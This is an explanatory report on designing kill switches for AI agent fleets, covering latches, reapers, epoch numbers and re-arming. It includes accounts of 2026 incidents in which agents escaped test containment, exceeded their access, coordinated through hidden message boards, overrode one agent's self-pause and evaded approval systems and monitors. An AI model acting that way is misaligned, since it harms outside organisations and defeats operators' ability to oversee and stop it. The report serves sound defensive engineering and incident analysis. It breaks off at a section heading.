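# Kill switches for AI agent systems: blocking new runs, terminating running containers and restoring service

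## What is a kill switch for an AI agent system, and what does it have to stop?

A kill switch for an AI agent system is a control that lets an operator block new agent runs, end the runs in progress and keep the system stopped until a person restores service. An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write because software connects it to tools. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from launch to end. The operator is the person or team with the authority to stop and restore the system.

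The idea of a kill switch comes from industrial machinery, where emergency-stop buttons and dead-man's controls halt a machine regardless of what it is doing. Lee, Kim and Park point out in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that in this tradition the ability to halt a process lies outside the process. A kill switch built on that principle does not depend on the model obeying an instruction to stop.

The term reached the US Congress in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that a test of its models had ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to halt them. In October, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued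 *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its technical controls include mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate agent activity. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* reports that there is no overarching design standard, and vendors sell quite different things under the name.

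### The parts of an agent system

A language model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in the reply, sends the results back, and repeats until the work is done. Each action, such as reading a file, running a command or opening a web page, is a tool call. An agent may also start other agents, called sub-agents or helpers, each with its own loop. The US guidance defines agent systems similarly, as at least one model plus "scaffolding software", possibly with several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

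The harness matters for stopping an agent because it determines which actions the agent can take. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an instruction to stop is of little use while the agent can still use its tools.

A run usually has its own container, a group of processes that the operating system separates from everything else on the same machine (the host). Some operators also run containers inside a dedicated virtual machine. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the computer-security company CrowdStrike, describes this setup, in which a compromised harness damages only a disposable guest system.

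People rarely start runs by hand. Jobs wait in a queue, and a scheduler picks the next one and places it on a host with room for it. The queue and scheduler are part of the control plane, the software that queues, launches, tracks and stops runs. Stopping an agent system is difficult mostly because the control plane is separate from the runs and keeps working after any one of them ends.

A run needs credentials to reach the outside world. These are passwords, keys or tokens that other services accept as proof of authority. The run uses them to produce effects, which are actions that change something outside the run, such as sending an e-mail, making a payment or writing to a database. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines an effect's commit point as the moment the effect happens, after which the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. A stop can prevent an e-mail that the tool is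 still composing from being sent, but it cannot recall one that the tool has already handed over for delivery. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, likewise calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026).

### Why closing one process is not enough

Software that runs jobs on many machines treats a vanished process as a fault to repair. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers, a Job runs its containers in a Pod. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the Job will start a new Pod if the first one fails or someone deletes it. This is useful when a machine breaks down, but it also means that an operator who deletes a misbehaving agent's Pod and leaves the Job in place may get a new copy of the agent. OKD is a distribution of Kubernetes,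 and its reference *job batch v1* describes a setting that creates the replacement while the old Pod is still shutting down, so both exist for a time.

Durable-execution software takes the principle further by keeping a record of each run outside the process that carries it out. Another process can then continue the run, so the end of a process is almost no evidence that the run has ended. Restate's *a remote control for your agents*, for example, advertises an orchestrator that makes sure each invocation runs to completion across failures and processes.

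Even when nothing is faulty, stopping a container can start a queued job, because the scheduler fills the freed place on the host. Replicas, which are identical copies of a service on several machines, are a separate problem because a stop signal has to reach every copy. The product documentation *Kill Switch* warns that the feature operates within a single process, and that a kill there does not propagate to agents on other servers or in other containers. This may be acceptable for a developer with one agent on one machine, but it is a serious limit for a kill switch that has to stop a fleet.

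Sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Callahan, in *Kill Switches for Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that closing the parent process may leave child work running elsewhere, and recommends stopping the whole graph of linked tasks as one unit. A single command can also continue after a stop. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for interrupting a program, during a 30-second command in a harness Joshi had built. The harness immediately reported that the command had aborted before completion, but in all three trials the command kept running and finished its side effect. Joshi tested only one mode of one harness, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in harnesses generally, but it shows that a message confirming a stop can be false.

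Every obvious way to stop an agent is incomplete, and Callahan gives several examples. Blocking access to the model prevents further reasoning but doesn't stop scripts that are already running. Killing the process may leave a retry in the queue, and revoking credentials doesn't stop computation on the local machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* concludes that there is "no single plug to pull", since capable systems run across many computers. A working kill switch has to combine several actions in the right order. If the operator clears the containers before blocking new launches, new containers appear while the old ones are shutting down.

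### The states of a system with a kill switch

Three mechanisms move an agent system through the sequence of states from stopping to returning to service. The latch is a stored stop state that blocks new runs until an authorised operator clears it. The reaper is the process that finds and terminates running agent containers, repeating until none is left. Re-arming clears the latch and restores services so that they accept runs and an operator can stop them again.

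| State | What is true of the system | What moves it to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | The control plane accepts and launches runs, and the switch is ready for use | An authorised person, or a rule that the operator has set, trips (activates) the switch |
| Tripped | The latch refuses new runs; existing containers are still working | The reaper begins its first search for running containers |
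| Reaping | The reaper terminates what it finds and searches again | No container remains, and checks confirm that nothing left over can cause an effect |
| Quiescent | No process, pending task or live credential from the stopped runs can cause an effect; the latch still holds | An authorised operator decides to restore service |
| Re-arming | Operators restore services under control, test them and clear the latch | A safe run gives its known correct result, and the stop mechanism passes its checks |
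| Armed again | The control plane accepts runs, and the switch can stop them | A further trip starts the sequence again |

A system may not be quiescent even when no containers are running. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for containing faults that spread between agents. In that system, live activity includes dispatched tasks that have not started, results that no agent has read, and pending effects, all of which may not appear in a list of running containers. The move from reaping to quiescent therefore requires positive evidence that none of this activity remains. If the operator cannot obtain that evidence, the system stays in the reaping state, even if it appears inactive.

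Returning to service similarly requires the operator to know that the next stop will work. A successful safe run, which is a harmless job with a known correct result, shows only that the service works. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises federal advice that operators should validate the monitors, the logging, the lists of permitted outside connections and the shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents. A service that accepts jobs with a broken switch is not armed. If a check fails during re-arming, or someone trips the switch again, the system returns to the tripped state.

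### Pauses, cancellations, limits and circuit breakers

A pause holds work so that it can continue later. In Kubernetes, for example, each Job has a suspend field that determines whether the controller creates Pods for it. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that is closer to a pause, because a single Restore command returns an agent to the exact state it held before the freeze. Operators have less reason to hesitate if they can undo a mistaken stop in seconds, but the restored state may contain whatever caused the trouble. In this report, a kill switch ends the runs, and any work worth repeating starts again as a new run.

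Agent frameworks also offer a pause for human approval before a sensitive action, but the pause may not stop every action. Khan tested five frameworks that offer this pause and found that in all of them a parallel action could execute during it.

Cancelling a run ends one piece of work, but new jobs can still start and the cancelled one may be retried. A rate limit lets the run continue and only reduces how often it can act. This difference is legally relevant because the Kill Switch Act, as Slashdot reports from the news site Quartz, refers to an ability to shut down, throttle or suspend models, and a throttled agent still produces effects. Prefactor, another vendor, distinguishes policies that apply to one action at a time from a kill switch, which is used when the agent must stop acting altogether.

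An automatic circuit breaker interrupts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, for instance when an agent spends too much in a minute. Cohorte AI's *Kill Switches* uses "circuit breaker" and "kill switch" interchangeably and takes the human out of the emergency stop, on the ground that a person reading an alert is too slow. But an automatic rule can trip a kill switch too, and the difference is in how the stop ends. Many circuit breakers let traffic through again after a waiting period, whereas a latched kill switch holds until an authorised person clears it.

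The term "kill switch" also refers to two unrelated devices. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence. Without one, Axios explains, an AI system would lose its computing power. KILLBENCH, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests text placed in web pages to make a hostile agent halt. People who do not control the machines running the agent could use this text as a defence.

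### How much a stop covers

An operator can apply a stop at different scopes:

- A single run, together with any sub-agents it has started.
- One agent, meaning every run of the same configured agent wherever it is executing.
- One workload type, such as all code-review jobs or all refund requests.
- The whole fleet, meaning every agent run that the control plane manages.

Vendors divide the range differently. MuleSoft offers stops for a request, a session, an agent instance or an entire tenant (one customer's whole account), and Prefactor for a run, an agent or all of a team's agents. Callahan lists eight levels, including stops on a single tool, model, user identity or budget. These stops cut across the scopes above, since blocking the payment tool prevents every agent from making payments but doesn't affect their other work.

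Stopping a single run or agent requires records that identify it. Callahan argues that every run must have its own identity, because a platform that recognises only the user or a shared service account cannot single out one run. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert similarly recommends taking an inventory of agents and assigning each agent workload an identity, so that an operator can revoke its access separately.

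A narrow stop can also miss work that the fault has already reached. Zhan and colleagues measured this in a smart-home service where a planning agent issued a schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule and sent commands to a lamp, while an independent automation agent controlled other devices. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun serving users. With no intervention, 13 faulty lamp commands went through after the alert. Rejecting the schedule at its source also let 13 through, because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the whole team around the faulty agent prevented all the faulty commands and kept the independent automation running, but it took the assistant out of service. Blocking every device command also protected the lamp, but it blocked all ten commands that the automation agent should have sent.

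Their own method traces which agents have read the faulty output and stops only those. Across their wider tests, it preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than the other methods that let nothing through. But in the smart-home case with the late alert, its default form did no better than stopping the team. The method requires every message and action to pass through a runtime that records them, and the tests assumed that agents do not adapt to evade it. An operator without such records cannot tell how far a fault has spread, so a wider stop is safer, even though it interrupts healthy runs.

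### A running example

To illustrate a stop, this example uses a hypothetical service with 60 containers on three hosts and one run in each container. There are 25 jobs waiting in the queue, and the scheduler launches a new run every 2 seconds. Each container makes one external write, such as a change to a customer database, every 10 seconds. The system is armed, and nobody has tripped the switch yet.

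## What happened when laboratories had to stop their own agents in 2026?

OpenAI stopped its own agents several times in 2026. The best documented stop followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, with a timeline that gives many events to the minute in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Most of what is known about the response comes from OpenAI itself. The company hired CrowdStrike to help validate the main findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated how the models had behaved.

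The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each run had its own container without direct internet access. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet. They found ways to reach the internet through this service and to leave messages for one another in it. Many runs used the same service, so agents in later runs could read what earlier ones had left there.

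These runs were unlikely to end early on their own. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused after writing in its reasoning that the task did not cover harm to real infrastructure. Because no operator had ordered the pause, another agent could end it. That agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued.

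### The first alerts and the July 5 shutdown

Staff saw signs of trouble well before they stopped any agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about port sweeps, which probe a network for services that respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice.

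Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before that alert, and they kept using it until July 4, when their heavy activity made the service unavailable. This outage led to the first stop. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

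Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours later, at 01:16 the next morning. Over the same two days, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known weak points and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

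At 12:06 a.m. on July 8, agents reached an outside website again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI attributes the renewed escape to a separate, previously unknown weakness, so the July 5 repairs may have worked as intended. The timeline also includes three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. These failures were weak evidence that the service was safe, because they covered only the methods used in those attempts.

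The July 5 stop covered a service and a set of credentials, but it did not extend to the evaluation for more than two days and never extended to the model. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later activity while the earlier message board and internet route were open, and rebuilding the package service could not undo that training. The company thinks the training reinforced unauthorised communication between agents and probably made a message board a more obvious idea to them.

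According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident also did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. One team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call responders had identified it again on June 27. Restarting after two days is easier to justify when the problem is a damaged package service than when agents are sharing ways around the controls.

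### Ten days to stop one family of models

Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI's response to its agents began on July 19 with a separate alert on its own network.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
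| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts linked to the package service |
| July 19, 14:43 | Agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets |
| July 19, 15:59 | Agents gained full control of a host |
| July 19, 16:48 | An agent created an administrator account |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the evaluation |
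| July 20, 00:55 | Responders deleted the administrator account |
| By July 20 | OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym launches |
| By July 23 | Staff reported that all workloads using the model family had shut down, and OpenAI locked down the model weights |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the main model and on models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down a further checkpoint from the same family |

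Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and inference means running a trained model.

Responders stopped the first runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and in that time agents did some of their most serious damage to OpenAI's own systems. Responders connected the alert with ExploitGym only later, so at first they did not know which runs to stop. Stopping every run in the research environment would have avoided that problem, but it would have interrupted a great deal of unrelated work because of one unexplained alert. Even an immediate stop on July 19 would have come six days after the main intrusion at Hugging Face.

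In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by models, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. All of these were outside the runs' containers, so ending the runs would not have removed them. The administrator account from July 19, for example, still existed more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs.

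OpenAI also introduced what it calls a "hard-fail" for ExploitGym, which prevented the evaluation from running, and removed it from the list of available evaluations. This was in effect a latch for one type of workload. Responders began disabling the evaluation when they began stopping active runs, but the block was complete only by July 20. OpenAI does not report whether any new runs started in between.

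Other measures affected the whole research environment. OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access from its research containers, required every workload to run inside a small virtual machine and eventually removed the package service. It also started to rebuild the compromised cluster, its database and its storage from scratch. Simply restarting the old systems would have been risky because agents had planted a substitute container image under a trusted name, and a restarted test container could have downloaded and run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had done so.

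The last three entries in the table suggest that OpenAI did not have a complete list of what it needed to stop. Staff reported the model family shut down by July 23, but six days later the company found another checkpoint, which it describes as low-traffic. Such a checkpoint is easy to overlook but can still run agents. The July 25 entry may mean either that some work on the main model had continued after July 23, or that OpenAI extended the stop to training and derived models that the first report had not covered.

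Stopping only the model behind the Hugging Face break-in would not have ended all of the activity. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI now plans company-wide tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, which suggests that responders had no single way to do this in July.

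### What OpenAI allowed to run again

After July 20, OpenAI stopped restarting work as a block and required separate clearance for each workload, according to its technical report. The conditions covered the workload's environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed disabled inside the company, and even lower-risk cyber evaluations were not cleared automatically. OpenAI moved the main model's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

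OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause across the company's research clusters. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused inference with its most advanced models wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

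For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, four weeks after the incident, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next major model. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new environments.

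As one condition for resuming, OpenAI required new monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. The company estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored inference. The extra computing, the engineering work and the delays made the second restart far more expensive than the one on July 7, when OpenAI repaired a single service and continued.

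In a separate case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model found ways around an approval system. OpenAI rebuilt the safety system to monitor whole sequences of actions, because each step could look acceptable even when the result was not. It also turned the incidents into new evaluations, which show whether a system still fails in the same ways but can't cover failures that nobody has seen yet.

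Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also halted its external cyber evaluations from July 23, and reported in an August 31 post that it had partly resumed them. The company has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Halting one type of work doesn't require a list of every copy of a model, which OpenAI seems to have lacked. But the same models can keep running in other work, so such a halt is enough only if the danger comes from the work and not from the model.

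### Whether an earlier stop would have prevented the break-in

OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner, but its two accounts of August 26 differ slightly. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying post that they "should have". It does not claim in either that an earlier stop would have protected Hugging Face.

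The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running cyber evaluations, mainly ExploitGym. If the on-call staff had stopped ExploitGym on June 27 and kept it stopped until mid-July, those runs would not have happened, which arguably would have prevented the break-in.

Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would probably have helped only if OpenAI had also set stricter conditions for restarting it. When OpenAI intervened on July 5, it had clear evidence that agents had administrator access to the package service, yet cyber evaluations were running again two days later. A stop on June 27, based on weaker evidence, might have been just as short. It also would not necessarily have revealed the weakness that agents used from July 8, since nobody knew of it. Agents had also reached the internet in May during training runs unrelated to ExploitGym, so stopping one evaluation would not have closed every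 route to the internet.

OpenAI says that if the new monitoring system it had deployed by late August had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because nobody was using those monitors on the evaluations at the time. But OpenAI made this judgement after the events were known, and it had used hindsight to make the monitors in its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. An alert also doesn't stop an agent by itself. On June 27, responders received an alert and correctly identified its source, but the evaluation continued.

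### The September pause

On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in a network filter and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot reports that this time the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should have followed failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Stan (2026) gives the same figure in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. In the running example, one container would make 900 external writes in that time, and the full fleet of 60 would make 54,000.

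In July, responders took five and a half hours to start stopping runs, partly because they first had to find out where the activity came from. In September, the system detected the problem and a person saw the alert, so almost all of the delay came from the stop itself. OpenAI revised its response procedures as a result, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. By then, OpenAI's new rules on who receives an alert and when they must pause a run had been public for a month.

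Mediafax also reports that OpenAI's later review found other agents that had reached outside services by a similar route, and that the monitoring system had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases, OpenAI's process had classed the attempt to get out as a failure because the agent did not get the information it sought, even though its requests had already reached systems outside the isolated environment.

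OpenAI first stopped the affected run. Its incident report, as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), then announced a pause of all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). OpenAI also decided to start a new training run instead of continuing to train the model involved.

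OpenAI announced the pause on September 25. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, links it to another disclosure a few hours earlier, that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI's own report links the pause to the September 20 run. It was the company's second halt in three months, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient. OpenAI told reporters that it expected to need to "hit pause" again.

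The pause ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with its most advanced models. The company says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on September 20, the day of the incident. The restart came six days after the public announcement, and OpenAI did not disclose the restart until October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

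Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and used them to escape their sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), move between systems, communicate across boundaries and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. If it had only closed the September 20 gap and restarted, as it had done with the known weak points in July, these other routes would have remained open. This is the best evidence in either case that a quick restart is risky, because agents actually used these routes in the tests.

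It is less certain that the environment was safe by October 1. OpenAI says that its testers found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. This is a much weaker claim than saying that no route existed, and the attackers in the exercise were OpenAI's own agents. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

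Meanwhile, OpenAI was still discovering what its agents had done in earlier runs. On June 18, one had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal. According to Mediafax, OpenAI identified the incident only on August 11, while reviewing past activity, and informed the Australian government on September 10. By late October, it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

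Training has continued under tighter limits since the restart. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also said that it continues to red-team the environment by having its strongest models try to get out.

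## How does a latch keep new runs from starting?

A latch should block new runs from the moment someone trips it. OpenAI's hard-fail for ExploitGym was complete only by the day after responders began to impose it. AI rules give little help with designing a latch, while the rules for machinery are much more exact. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

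### Emergency stops on machines

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850, is the international standard for emergency stops. It requires that a person can trigger the stop with a single action, and that the stop holds until a person resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may take effect on the stopped operations. The reset must be intentional and must not start the machine.

The EU's Machinery Regulation has nearly the same rule. Disengaging an emergency stop "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting" (EUR-Lex). The regulation starts to apply on January 20, 2027, according to Cristal Standards (2025).

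Keeping release separate from restart protects people the operator cannot see. IDEC, a maker of emergency-stop switches, describes maintenance work with several people inside the danger zone. Each person puts their own padlock on the pressed switch and keeps the key, so nobody else can release the switch. A latch can work similarly if it stores a separate hold for each team that has a reason to keep the system stopped, and opens only when no holds remain.

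| Rule for machines | Source | Equivalent for an agent system |
|---|---|---|
| The stop holds until a person resets it | ISO, EUR-Lex | The latch stays in durable storage and has no expiry time |
| No start command takes effect while the stop holds | ISO | Every path that can start a run checks the latch |
| Stop controls have priority over start controls | EUR-Lex | A trip overrides any launch that has not yet gone through |
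| The reset does not start the machine | ISO, EUR-Lex | Clearing the latch launches nothing, and jobs from before the trip need new authorisation |
| Losing or regaining power or a network connection must not cause an unexpected start | EUR-Lex | A launcher that cannot read the latch does not launch |
| The stop covers related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running | EUR-Lex | The latch also covers retries, timers and autoscalers |
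| The stop is a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute | ISO, EUR-Lex | Isolation, permissions and monitoring must be adequate without it |

The rule on resets takes more work to follow in software than on a machine because an agent system, unlike a machine, has a queue that stores start commands while the system is stopped.

### Storing the latch

The simplest latch is a flag in the memory of the program that runs the agents. The product described in *Kill Switch* works roughly like this. It inserts a blocking rule at priority 999, which overrides every other rule, and then tries to mark the agent as quarantined in storage. A field in the record shows whether the storage update worked. A block that exists only in memory is lost when the process restarts, which can easily happen during an incident.

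A latch in durable storage survives restarts of the scheduler, the launchers (the programs that start containers) and the hosts. The trip command should report success only after the store has confirmed the write. Otherwise an operator may believe the latch is set when a crash has erased it.

Even a durable latch can release itself if it has an expiry time. LenserFight's *lf kill-switch*, the manual for a command-line tool, describes a platform-wide switch with an optional expiry. Without an expiry, the switch holds until someone lifts it. An expiry guards against a forgotten stop, but agents may then start again with nobody watching. A reminder to the operator would also guard against a forgotten stop, without breaking the rule that only a person resets it.

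The store must also be out of the agents' reach. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends protecting records and shutdown controls from modification by the agents. In July, for example, the agents would have controlled a latch on OpenAI's package service. The store therefore needs its own accounts and hosts, on a network that the runs' containers cannot reach. Launchers need permission to read the latch but not to change it.

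The Machinery Regulation similarly prohibits a machine from changing the settings or rules of its own safety functions, even while it is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software, whether legitimate or not. For a latch, that means recording every trip, every clearance and every failed attempt at either in a log that agents cannot edit.

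### Checking at admission and again at launch

Checking the latch at admission, when a job enters the queue, is useful because the person or program submitting the job learns that the system is stopped. But it doesn't keep jobs already in the queue from starting. If the system in the running example checked the latch only at admission, all 25 waiting jobs could still start over about 50 seconds, as long as places on the hosts kept coming free.

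A second check is therefore necessary just before launch. Many systems would do this by polling, where each launcher reads the latch at fixed intervals and acts on the last value it read. Suppose the launchers poll every 5 seconds and one run starts every 2 seconds. If someone trips the switch just after a reading, the launchers use an out-of-date value for almost 5 more seconds, and two or three more runs start. If someone trips it at a random moment, the delay averages 2.5 seconds and the number of late runs averages 1.25.

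Even two or three new runs on top of the 60 already running can undermine the rest of the stop, because a reaper that has already listed the running containers may miss any that start afterwards. If three late runs survived for a minute, they would make 18 external writes.

Sending launchers a stop message is usually faster than having them poll, but the delay depends on load. Zhan and colleagues measured how long their signed control commands took to reach each of three sites. In pilot runs, 99% of commands arrived within 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on the site. In the main runs, that figure reached 2,299 milliseconds at the busiest site, long enough for one or two late launches in the running example. Delays are likely to be longer during an incident in which agents are flooding the system.

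Reading the latch at each launch removes the polling gap and needn't add many reads. Three launchers that poll every 5 seconds make 36 reads a minute, whereas checking at each launch makes 30 if there are 30 launches a minute. Joshi describes the same choice inside a single harness. Checking once per step requires fewer checks but can let a tool call run before the next one, while checking before every tool call and model request closes that gap.

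A very short gap remains even then. A launcher can read "armed", an operator can trip the switch a few milliseconds later, and the launcher can then start the container. Zhan and colleagues deal with this problem for effects with a lock that only one process can hold at a time. Their gateway rechecks each registered effect when it commits, while holding the lock that a stop command also needs. If the stop comes first, it blocks the effect; otherwise, the gateway has a record of the effect.

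Launches can follow the same pattern. The launcher checks the latch and records the launch in a single transaction, which the store completes as a whole or not at all. The reaper can then find any launch recorded before the trip, even if its container hasn't appeared yet, and any launch attempted after the trip fails. Such races are hard to test, however. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

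### When a launcher cannot read the latch

If the store doesn't respond, a launcher must either fail open, which means it treats the system as armed and keeps launching runs, or fail closed, which means it treats the system as stopped and launches nothing.

Failing closed makes every launch depend on the latch store. In the running example, a ten-minute outage would delay 300 launches. A store with 99.9% availability is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, which would delay about 1,300 launches. The jobs stay in the queue and existing runs continue, so the operator loses no work.

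The time the check takes matters much less. Khan built a gate outside the agent framework that has to admit every effect before it happens, and found that it added about 1 millisecond to each write. With durable storage, the gate handled about 12,000 admissions a second on one machine. These are Khan's measurements of Khan's own software, and they concern effects rather than container launches, but that capacity is far more than a fleet launching one run every 2 seconds needs.

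As a compromise, some operators will want launchers to keep using their last reading for, say, 30 seconds when the store doesn't answer. This avoids delays from short outages, but it allows up to 15 late runs if the latch trips just as a launcher loses its connection. The two may well happen together, because runaway agents can overload the services around them, as they did with OpenAI's package service on July 4. Keeping copies of the store on several machines protects better against outages, provided that a launcher never accepts an answer from a copy that has fallen behind.

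If the store is down, the operator's trip command also cannot reach it. No new runs start during the outage, but launches would resume when the store came back still showing "armed". So the trip command must keep retrying until the store confirms the write, and report until then that the stop is not yet latched.

In some services, refusing to start an agent could do harm, such as when it monitors equipment. If the service has to continue, *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. This is better than a launcher that fails open, which lets every kind of run start, because the replacement can be a simple program or a person.

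### Epoch numbers

The design so far blocks launches only while the latch is set. When an operator clears it, the scheduler would start the 25 old jobs in the queue within a minute, although nobody has decided that they should run. That would break the rule that a reset permits a restart but does not trigger one. One of those jobs may also be the one that caused the stop.

An epoch number stops jobs admitted before a trip from launching after the latch is cleared. The store keeps this number next to the latch and raises it by one at every trip. Each job receives the current number at admission and can launch only if its number still equals the one in the store. If the epoch is 7 before the trip, all 25 jobs carry a 7. The trip raises the epoch to 8, and clearing the latch leaves it there, so the old jobs fail the check until someone authorises them again.

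Epochs also cover a launcher that misses the stop entirely. If it loses its connection, and an operator trips and clears the switch before it reconnects, the latch looks the same as before. The number doesn't, so the launcher can no longer start jobs that it accepted earlier. In pseudocode, a latch for the whole fleet needs four operations:

```
trip():                              # one transaction
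    latch.state = STOPPED
    latch.epoch = latch.epoch + 1

admit(job):
    latch = read_latch()             # error or timeout: refuse
    if latch.state != ARMED: refuse
    job.epoch = latch.epoch
    put job in queue

launch(job):
    in one transaction:
        latch = read_latch()         # error or timeout: refuse
        if latch.state != ARMED: refuse
        if job.epoch != latch.epoch: refuse
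        record job as launched
    start container

clear(reviewed_epoch):               # one transaction
    if latch.epoch != reviewed_epoch: refuse
    latch.state = ARMED              # starts nothing
```

The argument to the last operation prevents an operator from clearing a newer stop by mistake. Suppose an operator has reviewed stop 8, but someone trips the switch again before the operator clears it. The epoch is now 9, so the clearance fails. The rules for who may clear the latch, and after which checks, are part of re-arming.

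Restoring a backup of the store made before the trip undoes the trip, because it sets the latch back to "armed" and the epoch back to 7. Launchers should therefore record the highest epoch they have read and refuse to launch when the store shows a lower one. They should also treat an empty store as stopped.

Epochs reject healthy jobs along with harmful ones. With narrower latches, such as one per workload type, tripping a latch invalidates only the jobs it covers. A launch must then pass every latch that covers it, including the fleet-wide latch.

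### Covering every way to start a run

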